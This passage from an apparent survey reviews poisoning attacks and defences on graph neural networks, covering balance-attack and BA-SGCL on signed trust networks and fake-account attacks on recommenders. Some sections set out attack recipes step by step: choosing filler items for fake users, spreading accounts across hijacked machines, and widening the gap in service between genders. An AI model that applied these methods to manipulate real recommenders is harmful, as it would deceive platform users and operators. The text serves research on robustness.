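The repair fails because very different sign patterns can have the same balance degree. Take the four people from the previous section, who all trusted one another until an attacker turned Ann–Bob and Carol–Dan into distrust. All four triangles are now unbalanced. Three fully balanced patterns are each two flips away, and only one of them is the original:

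| Links the repair flips | Resulting pattern | Signs matching the original |
|---|---|---|
| Ann–Bob and Carol–Dan | Everyone trusts everyone | 6 of 6 |
| Ann–Dan and Bob–Carol | Ann and Carol against Bob and Dan | 2 of 6 |
| Ann–Carol and Bob–Dan | Ann and Dan against Bob and Carol | 2 of 6 |

The balance degree gives no reason to prefer the original signs. Each of the six links belongs to two unbalanced triangles, so flipping any one of them raises the balance degree from 0 to 0.5. Flipping the opposite link then raises it to 1. A repair that chose its first flip at random would recover the original signs one time in three. Otherwise it would still raise the balance degree to 1 but reduce the number of correct signs from four to two.

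The ambiguity grows quickly with the size of the network. A connected network of $n$ people has $2^{n-1}$ perfectly balanced patterns of signs, one for each way of dividing the people into at most two factions. That makes 8 patterns for four people and 512 for ten.

Zhou and colleagues call this problem the "Irreversibility of Balance-related Information". The name is stronger than the experiment justifies, because they tried only one repair method, which used only information about balance. Other evidence might identify the right pattern. In the example, a defender who knew that trust is much more common than distrust would correctly choose the pattern in which everyone trusts everyone. The same rule would fail if the four had started as two hostile pairs, Ann and Carol against Bob and Dan, and the attacker had turned Ann–Dan and Bob–Carol into trust, because the poisoned network would be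 identical.

### RSGNN

An earlier model, *RSGNN*, had already combined balance with other criteria for repairing a network. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed it to withstand random errors in the signs, not deliberate attacks. RSGNN learns a cleaned network and the node embeddings at the same time. According to Wu and colleagues, training favours a cleaned network with few links, similar features at the two ends of each link, and a high balance degree.

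Restoring balance does help with random errors. Wu and colleagues report that with 20 per cent of signs flipped at random on Bitcoin-OTC, SGCN had an AUC of 0.743 by itself and 0.778 as part of RSGNN. On Bitcoin-Alpha the gain was smaller, from 0.716 to 0.722.

Balance-attack reverses RSGNN's advantage over plain SGCN. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on Bitcoin-Alpha, both models had an AUC of about 0.80 with no attack. With 10 per cent of signs flipped, RSGNN was slightly ahead, at 0.707 compared with 0.692. With 20 per cent flipped, it was behind, at 0.602 compared with 0.653. RSGNN also finished behind on Bitcoin-OTC and Slashdot, but was 0.01 ahead on Epinions.

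The weakness seems specific to attacks on balance. Under FlipAttack, which aims to cause wrong predictions, RSGNN beat SGCN by 0.02 to 0.04 on all four networks at the 20 per cent budget. One likely reason is that random errors leave most triangles balanced, so the triangles around a wrong sign usually indicate the right correction. After balance-attack, the surrounding triangles mostly indicate the wrong correction.

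RSGNN's designers justify its emphasis on balance with a proof about unbalanced triangles, which Zhou and colleagues also cite in support of balance-attack. If Ann trusts Bob and Carol, who distrust each other, then Bob and Carol each have one friend and one enemy, so a signed GNN gives them the same embedding. Wu and colleagues object that this happens only if all three start with identical features. Researchers usually compute the starting features from the signed network, and when Wu and colleagues did this for an unbalanced triangle, all three nodes got different features.

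### How BA-SGCL works

Zhou and colleagues' own defence, BA-SGCL, trains on the poisoned network together with a more balanced copy, and learns embeddings that agree across the two. It therefore uses balance without relying on a repaired network alone.

1. Take the current flip probability $\Delta_{ij}$ for every link. The model learns these probabilities as it trains.
2. Select the links with the highest probabilities, up to a fixed share, and draw flips for them at random. If $\hat A$ is the poisoned matrix and $E$ has a 1 wherever a flip occurs, the balanced copy is $A_p = \hat A - 2\hat A \circ E$, where $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry.
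3. Pass both networks through the same encoder. The encoder is SDGCN, which uses complex numbers to represent the sign and direction of a link together.
4. Compute a contrastive loss $L_{\text{con}}$ between the two sets of embeddings.
5. Join each node's two embeddings end to end, use them to predict the signs of the training links, and compute the prediction loss $L_{\text{label}}$.
6. Update the encoder and the flip probabilities, each with its own loss:

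$$L = \alpha L_{\text{con}} + L_{\text{label}}, \qquad L_{\text{balance}} = -D_3\big(\hat A - 2\hat A \circ \Delta\big).$$

Training adjusts the encoder to reduce $L$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the contrastive part. It adjusts the flip probabilities to reduce $L_{\text{balance}}$, the negative of the balance degree $D_3$, computed from each link's average sign. For example, a trust link with a flip probability of 0.25 has an average sign of $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. Zhou and colleagues allowed enough flips for the copy's balance degree to exceed 0.9 in most cases.

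A wrong flip in the copy should do less harm in BA-SGCL than in balance learning, because the encoder also receives the unrepaired network. However, BA-SGCL does not correct the labels, so $L_{\text{label}}$ still rewards the model for predicting the signs in the poisoned training data, including those the attacker flipped.

### Robustness or a better start

BA-SGCL had the highest AUC of the ten models that Zhou and colleagues tested, on all four networks and at every attack budget. A model can lead because it loses less under attack or because it was better to begin with, so the table gives the AUC before and after balance-attack flipped 20 per cent of signs. UGCL is usually the next best model, and SDGCN is BA-SGCL's encoder on its own.

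| Network | SDGCN | UGCL | BA-SGCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-Alpha | 0.859 → 0.693 | 0.865 → 0.725 | 0.894 → 0.747 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 0.884 → 0.730 | 0.895 → 0.766 | 0.910 → 0.792 |
| Slashdot | 0.894 → 0.670 | 0.888 → 0.692 | 0.895 → 0.765 |
| Epinions | 0.862 → 0.743 | 0.873 → 0.772 | 0.874 → 0.788 |

On Bitcoin-Alpha, BA-SGCL lost 0.147 and UGCL lost 0.140, so BA-SGCL leads there only because it started higher. On Slashdot, the two models started almost level, and BA-SGCL leads because it lost 0.13 while UGCL lost 0.20. On the other two networks, BA-SGCL lost only 0.01 to 0.02 less than UGCL.

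Differences that small may mean little. As a control, Zhou and colleagues trained a version of BA-SGCL with random flips in its copy instead of balancing ones. This version's AUC on the clean Bitcoin-Alpha network is 0.836 in one of their tables and 0.852 in another.

Balancing the copy made the model more robust on Slashdot, where the control lost 0.20 under balance-attack and BA-SGCL lost 0.13. On Bitcoin-Alpha, the control lost 0.13, slightly less than BA-SGCL, but it scored lower than BA-SGCL both before and after the attack.

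Even the result on Slashdot depends on the encoder. When Zhou and colleagues replaced SDGCN with SGCN as the encoder in BA-SGCL, the modified model lost more AUC under attack than plain SGCN on all four networks. On Slashdot it fell from 0.885 to 0.678, while plain SGCN fell from 0.816 to 0.634. The modified model still finished ahead, but only because it started with a large lead.

The Slashdot figures, which are the clearest evidence that BA-SGCL is robust, also come from the sample of 2,000 nodes, about 6 per cent of the full network. Zhou and colleagues used both bitcoin networks in full, and neither shows as large an advantage.

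BA-SGCL and UGCL were roughly tied on micro-F1. At the 20 per cent budget, BA-SGCL scored 0.809 on Bitcoin-Alpha and UGCL scored 0.800. UGCL led by 0.001 on both Bitcoin-OTC and Slashdot, and by 0.011 on Epinions. However, BA-SGCL had a higher macro-F1 on all four networks.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between the measures to the kinds of mistake the models made. On Bitcoin-Alpha, 42 per cent of BA-SGCL's mistakes were on positive links, compared with 60 per cent of UGCL's, and they count the lower share as an improvement. But the two models made about the same number of mistakes, so fewer on trusted traders would mean more on distrusted ones, whom the system is supposed to find.

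The breakdown of errors does not fit the dataset either. A micro-F1 of 0.81 means that BA-SGCL got about 19 per cent of the test links wrong. If 58 per cent of those were negative, the misclassified negative links alone would make up 11 per cent of all test links, but only 6 per cent of Bitcoin-Alpha's links are negative. Either some of the figures are wrong, or the test links were not a random sample of the clean network, so the F1 scores under attack deserve some caution.

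### FlipAttack and better-informed attackers

FlipAttack did more damage to BA-SGCL than balance-attack did on every network:

| Network | UGCL under FlipAttack | BA-SGCL under FlipAttack | BA-SGCL under balance-attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-Alpha | 0.630 | 0.674 | 0.747 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 0.703 | 0.722 | 0.792 |
| Slashdot | 0.681 | 0.703 | 0.765 |
| Epinions | 0.679 | 0.695 | 0.788 |

All figures are AUCs with 20 per cent of signs flipped. BA-SGCL still outperformed UGCL, but the large difference in their losses on Slashdot nearly disappeared, with BA-SGCL losing 0.19 and UGCL 0.21. The defence evidently works best against an attack on the quantity it is designed to restore.

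Zhou and colleagues tested only these two attacks, and neither takes BA-SGCL into account. An attacker who knew about the defence could flip signs so that the easiest way to restore balance produces the wrong factions, as two of the three repairs do in the four-person example. The attacker could also make false signs that fit the existing factions, as Zhang and Zhang's evasion attack tended to do on a synthetic network. A defence that works by restoring balance would be unlikely to change these signs.

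### Later defences

Several methods still rely on some form of balance. *Balancing Augmentation with Edge Utility Filter for Signed GNNs* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses a filter that checks the loops of three and four links containing each negative link, and discards the link as noise if too few of those loops are balanced. This could remove false distrust, but the filter does not check positive links, so an attacker could still disguise distrust as trust.

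*Robust Deep Signed Graph Clustering via Weak Balance Theory* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which groups nodes rather than predicting signs, uses a looser rule that accepts triangles of three mutual enemies and so allows more than two factions. This rule may describe real networks better, but it makes recovery more ambiguous. For four people who all know one another, it accepts 15 patterns of signs, compared with 8 under the ordinary rule.

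RIDGE, a method by Wu and colleagues, does not use balance. It estimates how reliable each link is and samples which links to keep in each round of training. It samples the labels in the same way, so a doubtful sign can be removed from both the network and the training labels. A penalty draws the probability of keeping a link towards 0.8, which stops the method from keeping or discarding everything. RIDGE also hides unhelpful features and limits how much information the embeddings take from the noisy input.

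A defence can work without raising balance, at least when the errors are random. On the two bitcoin networks with randomly flipped signs, the balance degree was almost the same before and after RIDGE's cleaning, yet predictions improved. With 20 per cent of signs flipped on Bitcoin-Alpha, SGCN had an AUC of 0.716 by itself, 0.722 in RSGNN and 0.759 in RIDGE.

Cleaning the labels accounts for part of the gain. RIDGE's AUC in that test was 0.733 without the penalty on labels and 0.747 without the penalty on the input. The label penalty also mattered more on Bitcoin-OTC, but the input penalty mattered slightly more on Slashdot and Epinions.

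RIDGE also scored higher than BA-SGCL under balance-attack, by 0.01 to 0.02 of AUC at the 20 per cent budget. Wu and colleagues took BA-SGCL's scores from the earlier paper instead of rerunning it, and they give no results for clean networks with the encoder used in this test. The drop between the 5 and 20 per cent budgets is a rough substitute for the drop from a clean network. On Bitcoin-Alpha the two methods lost nearly the same amount, with RIDGE falling from 0.863 to 0.768 and BA-SGCL from 0.847 to 0.747. The other networks showed a similar pattern, so RIDGE's lead may again come mostly from a higher starting score. Wu and colleagues did not test RIDGE against FlipAttack or an adaptive attack.

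Work on a related task, predicting trust in networks that change over time, addresses both issues more directly. *TCHG* (2026) reports performance under poisoning separately from the relative loss in performance. It claims better performance under poisoning, but not a consistently smaller loss. *CAT* (2025) tests its own model, which distinguishes the contexts in which people interact, against an adaptive poisoning attack. The attacker manipulates interactions across contexts to blur the boundaries between them. No one appears to have published a comparable test of BA-SGCL or RIDGE.

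## Promoting items by adding fake users to a recommender's graph

Anyone who opens an account can add to a recommender's data, so an attacker can usually poison its graph by adding new user nodes, without changing existing edges. The attacks described so far instead mostly add, delete or flip edges between existing nodes.

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the attacks by goal. A rival platform might want to spoil everyone's recommendations, while a seller wants to promote or demote particular items. Fang and colleagues point out that an attacker can push an item out of people's lists by promoting others, so demotion needs little separate study.

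### The user-item graph and LightGCN

Collaborative filtering recommends what people with similar histories chose. It needs no description of the users or the items, only a record of who chose what. That record is a matrix $R$ with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a 1 for each choice. The adjacency matrix of the matching graph is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & R \\ R^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

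where the blocks of zeros mean that no edge joins two users or two items.

The usual victim among GNN recommenders is *LightGCN* (2020). It is a GCN without the weight matrices and the non-linear function, so that only the mixing of neighbours remains:

$$e_u^{(l+1)} = \sum_{i \in N_u} \frac{e_i^{(l)}}{\sqrt{|N_u|\,|N_i|}}, \qquad e_i^{(l+1)} = \sum_{u \in N_i} \frac{e_u^{(l)}}{\sqrt{|N_u|\,|N_i|}}.$$

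$N_u$ is the set of items that user $u$ chose, and $N_i$ is the set of users who chose item $i$. Training adjusts only the starting vectors $e^{(0)}$. A node's final embedding is the average of its vectors over all layers, and the predicted preference $y_{ui}$ is the inner product of the user's embedding and the item's. The model recommends to each user the K highest-scoring items they have not yet chosen.

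The training loss, called Bayesian Personalized Ranking, compares each item $i$ that a user chose with items $j$ that the user did not choose:

$$L = -\sum_{u}\sum_{i \in N_u}\sum_{j \notin N_u} \ln \sigma(y_{ui} - y_{uj}),$$

plus a term that keeps the vectors small. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A pair with equal scores adds 0.69 to the loss, and a pair in which the chosen item leads by 2 adds only 0.13.

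A fake purchase is therefore both an edge along which vectors mix and a training example in which the attacker's item should outrank the others. Flipped signs in a signed network likewise affect both how vectors mix and what the model is trained to predict.

Fake accounts can easily move an obscure item's vector. Suppose $m$ fake accounts are the only ones that chose the item, each chose $k$ items in total, and all have the same vector $e$. After one layer, the item's vector is $\sqrt{m/k}\,e$, and genuine users contribute nothing to it. Adding accounts has diminishing returns, since four times as many only double the vector's length.

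### Accounts and edges as budgets

Attackers can sometimes change a real user's history. Fang and colleagues describe earlier work in which a malicious page made visitors' browsers send requests to YouTube, Amazon and Google in the visitors' names. This is hard to do on a large scale, and registering fake accounts is simpler. Providers look for many accounts sharing one internet address, so attackers spread theirs across hijacked computers.

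Papers on recommenders state the attacker's budget in accounts, whereas papers on node classification state it in edges, but one can be converted into the other. *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses DouBan, a set of film ratings with 2,831 users and 805,611 interactions. The attacker can add 28 fake accounts, 1 per cent of the number of users, and each account can have at most as many interactions as the average user, about 284. This allows up to about 8,000 new edges, or 1 per cent of the number in the graph.

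The percentages of added accounts and added edges agree because each fake account is as active as an average user. Otherwise they can differ widely. Fang and colleagues gave every fake account 11 ratings. Adding 1 per cent more accounts therefore adds only 0.1 per cent more edges on MovieLens 100K, where the average user rated 106 films, but 1.1 per cent more on Amazon Instant Video, where the average user rated fewer than 10 items.

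An attacker who adds fake users is more constrained than Metattack, even with the same number of edges. Metattack could place 8,000 edges anywhere in the graph, but an attacker with 28 fake accounts can add at most 28 edges to any one target item. The remaining edges only determine which genuine users those accounts resemble.

### Fang and colleagues' attack on a random-walk recommender

The recommender in this study gives each edge a weight equal to the rating and sends a random walker out from user $u$. At each step the walker returns to $u$ with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise follows an edge chosen in proportion to the ratings. The long-run share of time spent at each node, $p_u$, satisfies

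$$p_u = (1-\alpha)\,Q\,p_u + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}_u,$$

where $Q$ holds the step probabilities and $\mathbf{1}_u$ is 1 at $u$ and 0 elsewhere. The system recommends the unrated items where the walker spends most time.

A fake user links the items it rates to the target. Suppose nine genuine users and one fake user all rated an item 4. A walker that leaves this item by an edge goes to the fake user one time in ten. If the fake user also gave 5 to the target and 4 to nine other items, its ratings add up to 45, and the next step leads to the target one time in nine. About 1 per cent of the walkers that follow two edges from the item therefore reach the target.

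The items that a fake user rates as cover are called filler items, and choosing them is the main problem. Ideally the attacker would maximise the hit ratio directly, but it jumps whenever an item enters or leaves a list, and ratings have to be whole numbers. Fang and colleagues replace it with a smooth loss,

$$l_u = \sum_{i \in L_u} \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(p_{ui} - p_{ut})/b\right)},$$

where $L_u$ is the user's recommendation list, $t$ is the target, and $b$ is 0.01. This is roughly the number of listed items that outrank the target. An item level with the target counts as 0.5. One that leads it by 0.01 counts as 0.73, and one that trails by 0.01 counts as 0.27.

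The attack builds the fake users one at a time:

1. Treat the next fake user's ratings $w$ as continuous numbers between 0 and the maximum rating.
2. Use gradient descent to minimise $\|w\|^2 + \lambda \sum_u l_u$ over all genuine users who have not rated the target. The first term discourages large weights on many items.
3. Give the target the maximum rating.
4. Take the $n$ items with the largest weights as filler items.
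5. Draw each filler rating from a normal distribution fitted to the genuine ratings of that item, and round it.
6. Add the fake user to the graph and return to step 1.

The attack uses the optimisation only to choose which items to rate. Step 5 discards the computed weights, partly because they are approximate and partly because ordinary-looking ratings make the fake account similar to more real users.

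### How many users the attack reached

The comparison covered four older attacks. Three use fixed rules: the random attack picks filler items at random, the average attack does the same but imitates each item's usual ratings, and the bandwagon attack includes some highly rated items. The fourth, the co-visitation attack, was optimised for a different kind of recommender. The table shows the percentage of genuine users who had a randomly chosen target item in their top 10 recommendations when the attacker knew the algorithm and its restart probability $\alpha$.

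| Attack | MovieLens, 1% fake users | MovieLens, 5% | Amazon Video, 1% | Amazon Video, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Random | 0.30 | 0.52 | 3.77 | 26.92 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.49 | 3.97 | 27.75 |
| Bandwagon | 0.30 | 0.48 | 3.72 | 26.60 |
| Co-visitation | 0.30 | 0.50 | 3.78 | 26.88 |
| Fang and colleagues | 0.69 | 1.68 | 6.25 | 29.66 |

On MovieLens, the attack easily outperformed competing attacks but had very little effect. With 47 fake accounts, the target item reached about 16 of 943 people, two of whom would have seen it anyway, so the attacker registered more than three accounts for each extra person reached.

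On Amazon Video, adding 1 per cent fake users raised an unpopular item's hit ratio about 580 times, to 5.76 per cent, but from a starting point of only 0.01 per cent, or half a person on average. Most of the harm did not depend on the optimisation, since fake users with random filler items raised the ratio to 3.17 per cent. At a budget of 5 per cent, the optimised attack was barely ahead of the random one.

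Fang and colleagues suspect that Amazon Video is easier to attack because it is sparse. An average item there has 4.5 ratings, compared with 59 for an average film in MovieLens, so one fake rating captures a large share of the random walks that pass through the item. Because each fake account had a fixed 11 ratings, the attacker's share of the edges was also about ten times as large on Amazon Video as on MovieLens.

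Adding more filler items did not reliably help. On MovieLens it lowered the hit ratio, and Fang and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is that each extra rating adds a route to the fake user but makes a step from that user to the target less likely, and the best filler items are already in use.

### Transfer to other recommenders

An attacker who guessed the wrong restart probability did less damage, but still more than the older attacks.

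Fang and colleagues also tested the fake users on a recommender based on matrix factorisation, which uses no graph. It gives each user and item a short vector and predicts ratings from the products of these vectors. With 1 per cent of fake users on Amazon Video, the hit ratio rose from 0.01 to 41.6 per cent, far more than on the recommender they had designed the attack for. But fake users with random filler items raised it almost as much, to 41.4 per cent. On MovieLens, both attacks raised it from about 1.0 to 1.2 per cent.

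The effect of adding fake accounts transferred, but the benefit of carefully choosing their filler items did not. Most items on Amazon Video have only a handful of ratings, so about 50 top ratings for one item are enough to mislead matrix factorisation, whatever else the fake accounts rate. Evidence that an attack transfers should therefore always include a comparison with a random attack of the same size.

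### Removing the fake users that a detector finds

Fang and colleagues then gave the provider a detector. It describes each account by five numbers, such as how far the account's ratings deviate from each item's average, and compares them with those of 150 known fake and 150 genuine accounts. The provider generated the known fakes with the same attack it was trying to detect, an assumption that favours the provider.

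Even so, when fake users made up 3 per cent of all users, the detector missed 46 per cent of them on MovieLens and 34 per cent on Amazon Video. It also flagged 5 and 7 per cent of genuine users, respectively. Because genuine users far outnumbered fake ones, the detector caught about 100 fake users on Amazon Video but also flagged about 370 genuine ones, who would lose their personal recommendations.

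Removing every flagged account lowered the target's hit ratio on Amazon Video from 18.3 to 10.3 per cent. At a budget of 1 per cent the reduction was proportionally larger, from 6.3 to 2.0 per cent. The detector weakened the attack but did not stop it, even though the attacker had not tried to evade this detector.

### Attacks on GNN recommenders

In *Trust-GRS*, Mu, Liu and colleagues attribute part of the weakness of GNN recommenders to neighbourhood aggregation, which lets fake profiles influence the vectors of genuine users and items through the graph as well as through the training loss. Attacks on these models differ mainly in whose edges the attacker controls and how many people they want to reach.

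The masked topological attack in *Revisiting Item Promotion in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2022) uses no fake accounts. The attacker knows the model and adds edges from existing users, as a seller might by paying real customers to click. The attack follows the gradient of an objective that measures how widely the system recommends the target item. As with Metattack, the gradient is a noisy estimate of the effect of adding a whole edge, so the attack masks part of the objective to keep the noise from misdirecting the search. The paper reports that masking makes the attack much stronger. The tests cover both evasion, with a fixed model, and poisoning, with a retrained one. Using real users avoids the need to make fake profiles look real, but it is a strong assumption that a seller would have full knowledge of the model.

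**Moving one item for one user.** In *On the Vulnerability of Graph Learning-based Collaborative Filtering* (2023), the attacker wants a single user $u$ to see a single item $i$ higher in the list, and edits that user's own history to achieve it. Adding the edge between $u$ and $i$ is forbidden. The attack tries every other possible edge of the user, keeps the one that most increases

$$Z_{ui} - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{k \in B} Z_{uk},$$

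and repeats until it has changed up to 60 per cent as many edges as the user had. $Z$ is the predicted score and $B$ is the set of items ranked above the target. Subtracting their average matters because an edit that raises the target's score may raise its competitors' scores as well. With full knowledge, leaving this term out weakened the average improvement in rank on LastFM, a music dataset, from 89 to 82 per cent.

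An attacker with full knowledge of LightGCN improved the target's rank by 83 to 89 per cent on average across three datasets, which would move an item from 100th place to between 11th and 17th. With a separately trained surrogate LightGCN, the improvement was 65 to 82 per cent. Against NGCF, an older model that keeps the weight matrices that LightGCN drops, it was 33 to 47 per cent. These are evasion results because the model was never retrained. An attacker who can rewrite someone's history also already has considerable access to that person's account.

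The same paper proposes a defence that reduces an edge's weight when the embeddings at its two ends are more than a distance $\lambda$ apart. When the attack edges were computed without taking the defence into account, it cut the average improvement in rank to between 9 and 18 per cent. The paper also proves a limit on how far an attacker can move the logarithm of a score. For a two-layer model with item vectors of length 1, the limit is $\frac{10}{3}\lambda\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of edges changed. At the paper's settings of $\lambda = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.6$, this is 4, which still allows a score to grow 55-fold. The proof assumes that the starting embeddings stay the same, so the limit is not guaranteed once the model retrains on the poisoned graph.

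**GSPAttack.** Nguyen Thanh, Quach and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning GNN-based Recommender Systems with Generative Surrogate-based Attacks*, use fake accounts to attack a recommender without needing to see its weights. Their attack trains a surrogate recommender and generates fake users and purchases that promote the target item in the surrogate. It also tries to keep recommendations of all other items accurate, so that the operator sees no drop in overall quality. In their experiments on four datasets, it outperformed the attacks they compared it with.

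**AutoAttack** aims to promote an item to a chosen group of users with little effect on everyone else, because promoting it to people who would never buy it wastes the budget. According to Wang and colleagues (2025), it learns both the features and the edges of its fake users. The attacker needs to know the features of the people in the group so that the fake users can resemble them. The usual hit ratio is a poor measure of success because it is calculated over all users. If the group is 5 per cent of users and the attack reaches everyone in it, the hit ratio is still only about 0.05.

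Recent attacks try to use fewer fake accounts or exploit newer models. On a platform with 100 million users, one per cent is a million accounts, which few attackers could register unnoticed. *IndirectAD* (2025) first promotes a "trigger" item that suits the intended audience and is therefore easy to get recommended. Its fake users choose the trigger and the target item together, so that the target benefits from the trigger's success. The paper reports a noticeable effect with fake accounts equal to 0.05 per cent of users. Another attack, CLeaR, exploits the contrastive training that many newer recommenders use.

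### Attacks on fairness

An attacker may have no item to sell. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, consider one who wants a platform to serve women worse than men, for instance a competitor hoping to embroil it in a scandal or a lawsuit. The quantity to maximise is the gap in recommendation quality between two groups $G_1$ and $G_2$:

$$\left|\frac{1}{|G_1|}\sum_{u \in G_1} F(u) - \frac{1}{|G_2|}\sum_{u \in G_2} F(u)\right|,$$

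where $F(u)$ is the quality of user $u$'s list.

The attacker sees the training data but not the model, and uses matrix factorisation as a surrogate. A reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and reward, picks each fake user's items one at a time and then labels the account male or female. The surrogate is periodically retrained on the poisoned data, and the resulting gap is the program's reward. A GCN over the poisoned graph gives the program information about how the fake users connect to the real ones.

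The table gives the results before and after the attack for LightGCN and for NCF, a neural recommender that does not use a graph. The scores are NDCG multiplied by 100. NDCG is higher when relevant items are nearer the top of the list.

| Dataset and model | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, NCF | 5.25 → 5.61 | 5.16 → 5.43 | 0.09 → 0.18 |
| MovieLens-1M, LightGCN | 6.06 → 5.90 | 5.87 → 5.63 | 0.19 → 0.27 |
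| Last.fm, NCF | 24.64 → 23.67 | 24.44 → 21.46 | 0.20 → 2.21 |
| Last.fm, LightGCN | 26.01 → 23.29 | 23.86 → 19.27 | 2.15 → 4.02 |
| Last.fm, LightGCN with fairness training | 23.74 → 21.08 | 23.87 → 17.67 | 0.13 → 3.41 |

Wang and Ge report that the attack increased the gap by almost 300 per cent on average. Most of that increase comes from NCF on Last.fm, where the gap was initially tiny. An older promotion attack that they adapted for comparison produced an even larger gap in that setting, 3.04. The changes on MovieLens-1M are too small to mean much without a measure of variation between runs. The fake users even improved NCF's recommendations for both sexes on that dataset.

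The Last.fm results for LightGCN are more serious, although the attacker had a large budget of 60 fake accounts with 300 interactions each, or about 10 per cent of the users and 11 per cent of the edges. Fairness training, which penalises any difference between the two groups' training losses, removed nearly all of the gap on clean data but did not protect against the attack. The quality of women's recommendations fell by 26 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the ordinary model. Wang and Ge stress that the final gap was smaller with fairness training (3.41 compared with 4.02), but the attack widened the gap more with fairness training than without it.

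A hit ratio would register none of this harm, and average quality would show only part of it.

### GraphRfi

The detector that Fang and colleagues tested makes a yes-or-no decision about each account before the recommender trains. *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (2020) introduced a softer method, GraphRfi, which trains the recommender and the fraud detector together. A GCN computes each user's embedding and predicts ratings from it. A neural random forest, a set of decision trees that can train by gradient descent, estimates the probability $q_u$ that the user is genuine. In simplified form, the joint loss is

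$$L = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,i) \in E} q_u\,(\hat r_{ui} - r_{ui})^2 + \lambda L_{\text{fraud}},$$

where $E$ is the set of ratings, $\hat r_{ui}$ is the predicted rating and $r_{ui}$ the actual one. $L_{\text{fraud}}$ is the detector's error on users whose status the provider knows.

The detector and the recommender use each other's output. If the detector gives an account a 10 per cent chance of being genuine, the recommender gives its ratings a tenth of their normal weight. The detector uses the recommender's errors as evidence, so an account whose ratings are hard to predict looks more suspicious. A genuine user with odd tastes loses some influence but stays in the system, unlike the 370 people whom Fang and colleagues' detector would have removed.

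The method assumes that fake users rate less predictably than genuine ones, but a careful attacker can avoid this. Fang and colleagues' fake users rate their filler items as other users usually do, so only their rating of the target is unusual. If the target is new, only the fake users have rated it, and the recommender can learn to predict their top rating too, which may leave little error to detect.

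GraphRfi also assumes that the provider has reliable labels for past fraudsters, and that future ones will resemble them. *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022) attributes GraphRfi's remaining vulnerability to poisoning to this dependence on labels. If the provider has labelled a fake account as genuine, the account's ratings keep their full weight and the detector learns to classify similar accounts as genuine.

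## How contrastive learning affects item promotion in recommenders

Many newer recommenders add a contrastive loss to a model such as LightGCN. They train on

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + \omega L_{\text{con}},$$

where $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the ranking loss from the previous section, $L_{\text{con}}$ is InfoNCE computed over all users and items, and $\omega$ is a small weight. The extra term usually improves recommendations and keeps their overall quality steady when the data are noisy. However, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* that it also makes individual items easier to promote.

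They compared LightGCN with four contrastive models. SGL makes its altered copies by dropping nodes and edges, SimGCL and XSimGCL add noise to the embeddings, and SSL4Rec contrasts items using their features. The simplest attack was the random one, with the 1 per cent budget from the previous section. Its fake accounts, each as active as an average user, chose ten unpopular target items and random filler items. Recall at 50 stayed roughly level, but the targets reached more people in the contrastive models. The table gives the hit ratio at 50 as a percentage, next to the rate for a list of 50 items drawn at random:

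| Dataset | LightGCN | SSL4Rec | SGL | SimGCL | XSimGCL | Random list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DouBan | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Epinions | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.51 | 1.17 | 1.61 | 0.07 |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 1.43 |
| Yelp | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.13 |

The contrastive model had a higher hit ratio than LightGCN in all 144 comparisons, which covered four datasets, nine attacks and four contrastive models. The comparisons are not independent because they share datasets and a baseline, but chance is an unlikely explanation.

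The size of the effect is less impressive. On DouBan, 28 fake accounts got a target into the lists of about 17 of 2,831 users with XSimGCL, compared with 3 for LightGCN. On MovieLens-1M and Yelp, every model recommended the targets less often than a random list would, even after the attack. (If the hit ratio counts a user who sees any of the ten targets, which the paper leaves unclear, the rate for a random list would be up to ten times higher.)

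### The dispersion argument

Wang and colleagues (2023) attribute contrastive learning's effect on item promotion to the way InfoNCE spreads embeddings out. The ranking loss pulls a user's vector towards the items that user chose and away from the others. Popular items appear in many training examples, so many users' vectors end up near them. Unpopular items mostly serve as examples of what a user did not choose, so they end up far from most users' vectors.

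InfoNCE pushes the embeddings of every pair of different nodes apart, which spreads them out and leaves unpopular items closer to more users. This helps honest sellers of obscure products, but it should also help attackers, who usually want to promote an obscure item and now have to move it a shorter distance to reach those users.

The argument uses singular values to measure the spread of the embeddings, which are $N$ points in $d$-dimensional space. The largest singular value measures how far the points extend from the origin along their direction of greatest extent. Each later value measures the same thing along the direction of greatest extent at right angles to all the earlier ones. If one value is much larger than the rest, the points lie close to a line, and if all are equal, no direction dominates.

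For example, four copies of the vector (1, 0) have singular values 2 and 0. Two copies of (1, 0) and two of (0, 1) have singular values of 1.41 and 1.41. The squares add up to 4 in both cases because each of the four vectors has length 1.

Wang and colleagues (2023) computed the singular values of trained models and found that they fell steeply after the first few in LightGCN, but more gradually in the contrastive models. Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same on a third dataset, Gowalla, which records visits to places.

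### A bound that is too loose

Both papers offer a proof that contrastive training flattens the singular values. Multiply each singular value of one altered copy by the matching value of the other, and call the products $s_1, \dots, s_d$. With $s_{\max}$ for the largest of them, the claim is that

$$L_{\text{con}} < N\log N + N s_{\max} - (s_1 + \dots + s_d).$$

They argue that minimising the loss amounts to minimising the right-hand side, which would shrink the largest singular value and raise the others. But the right-hand side is an upper bound that can't fall below the values the loss could take anyway, so it doesn't constrain the loss.

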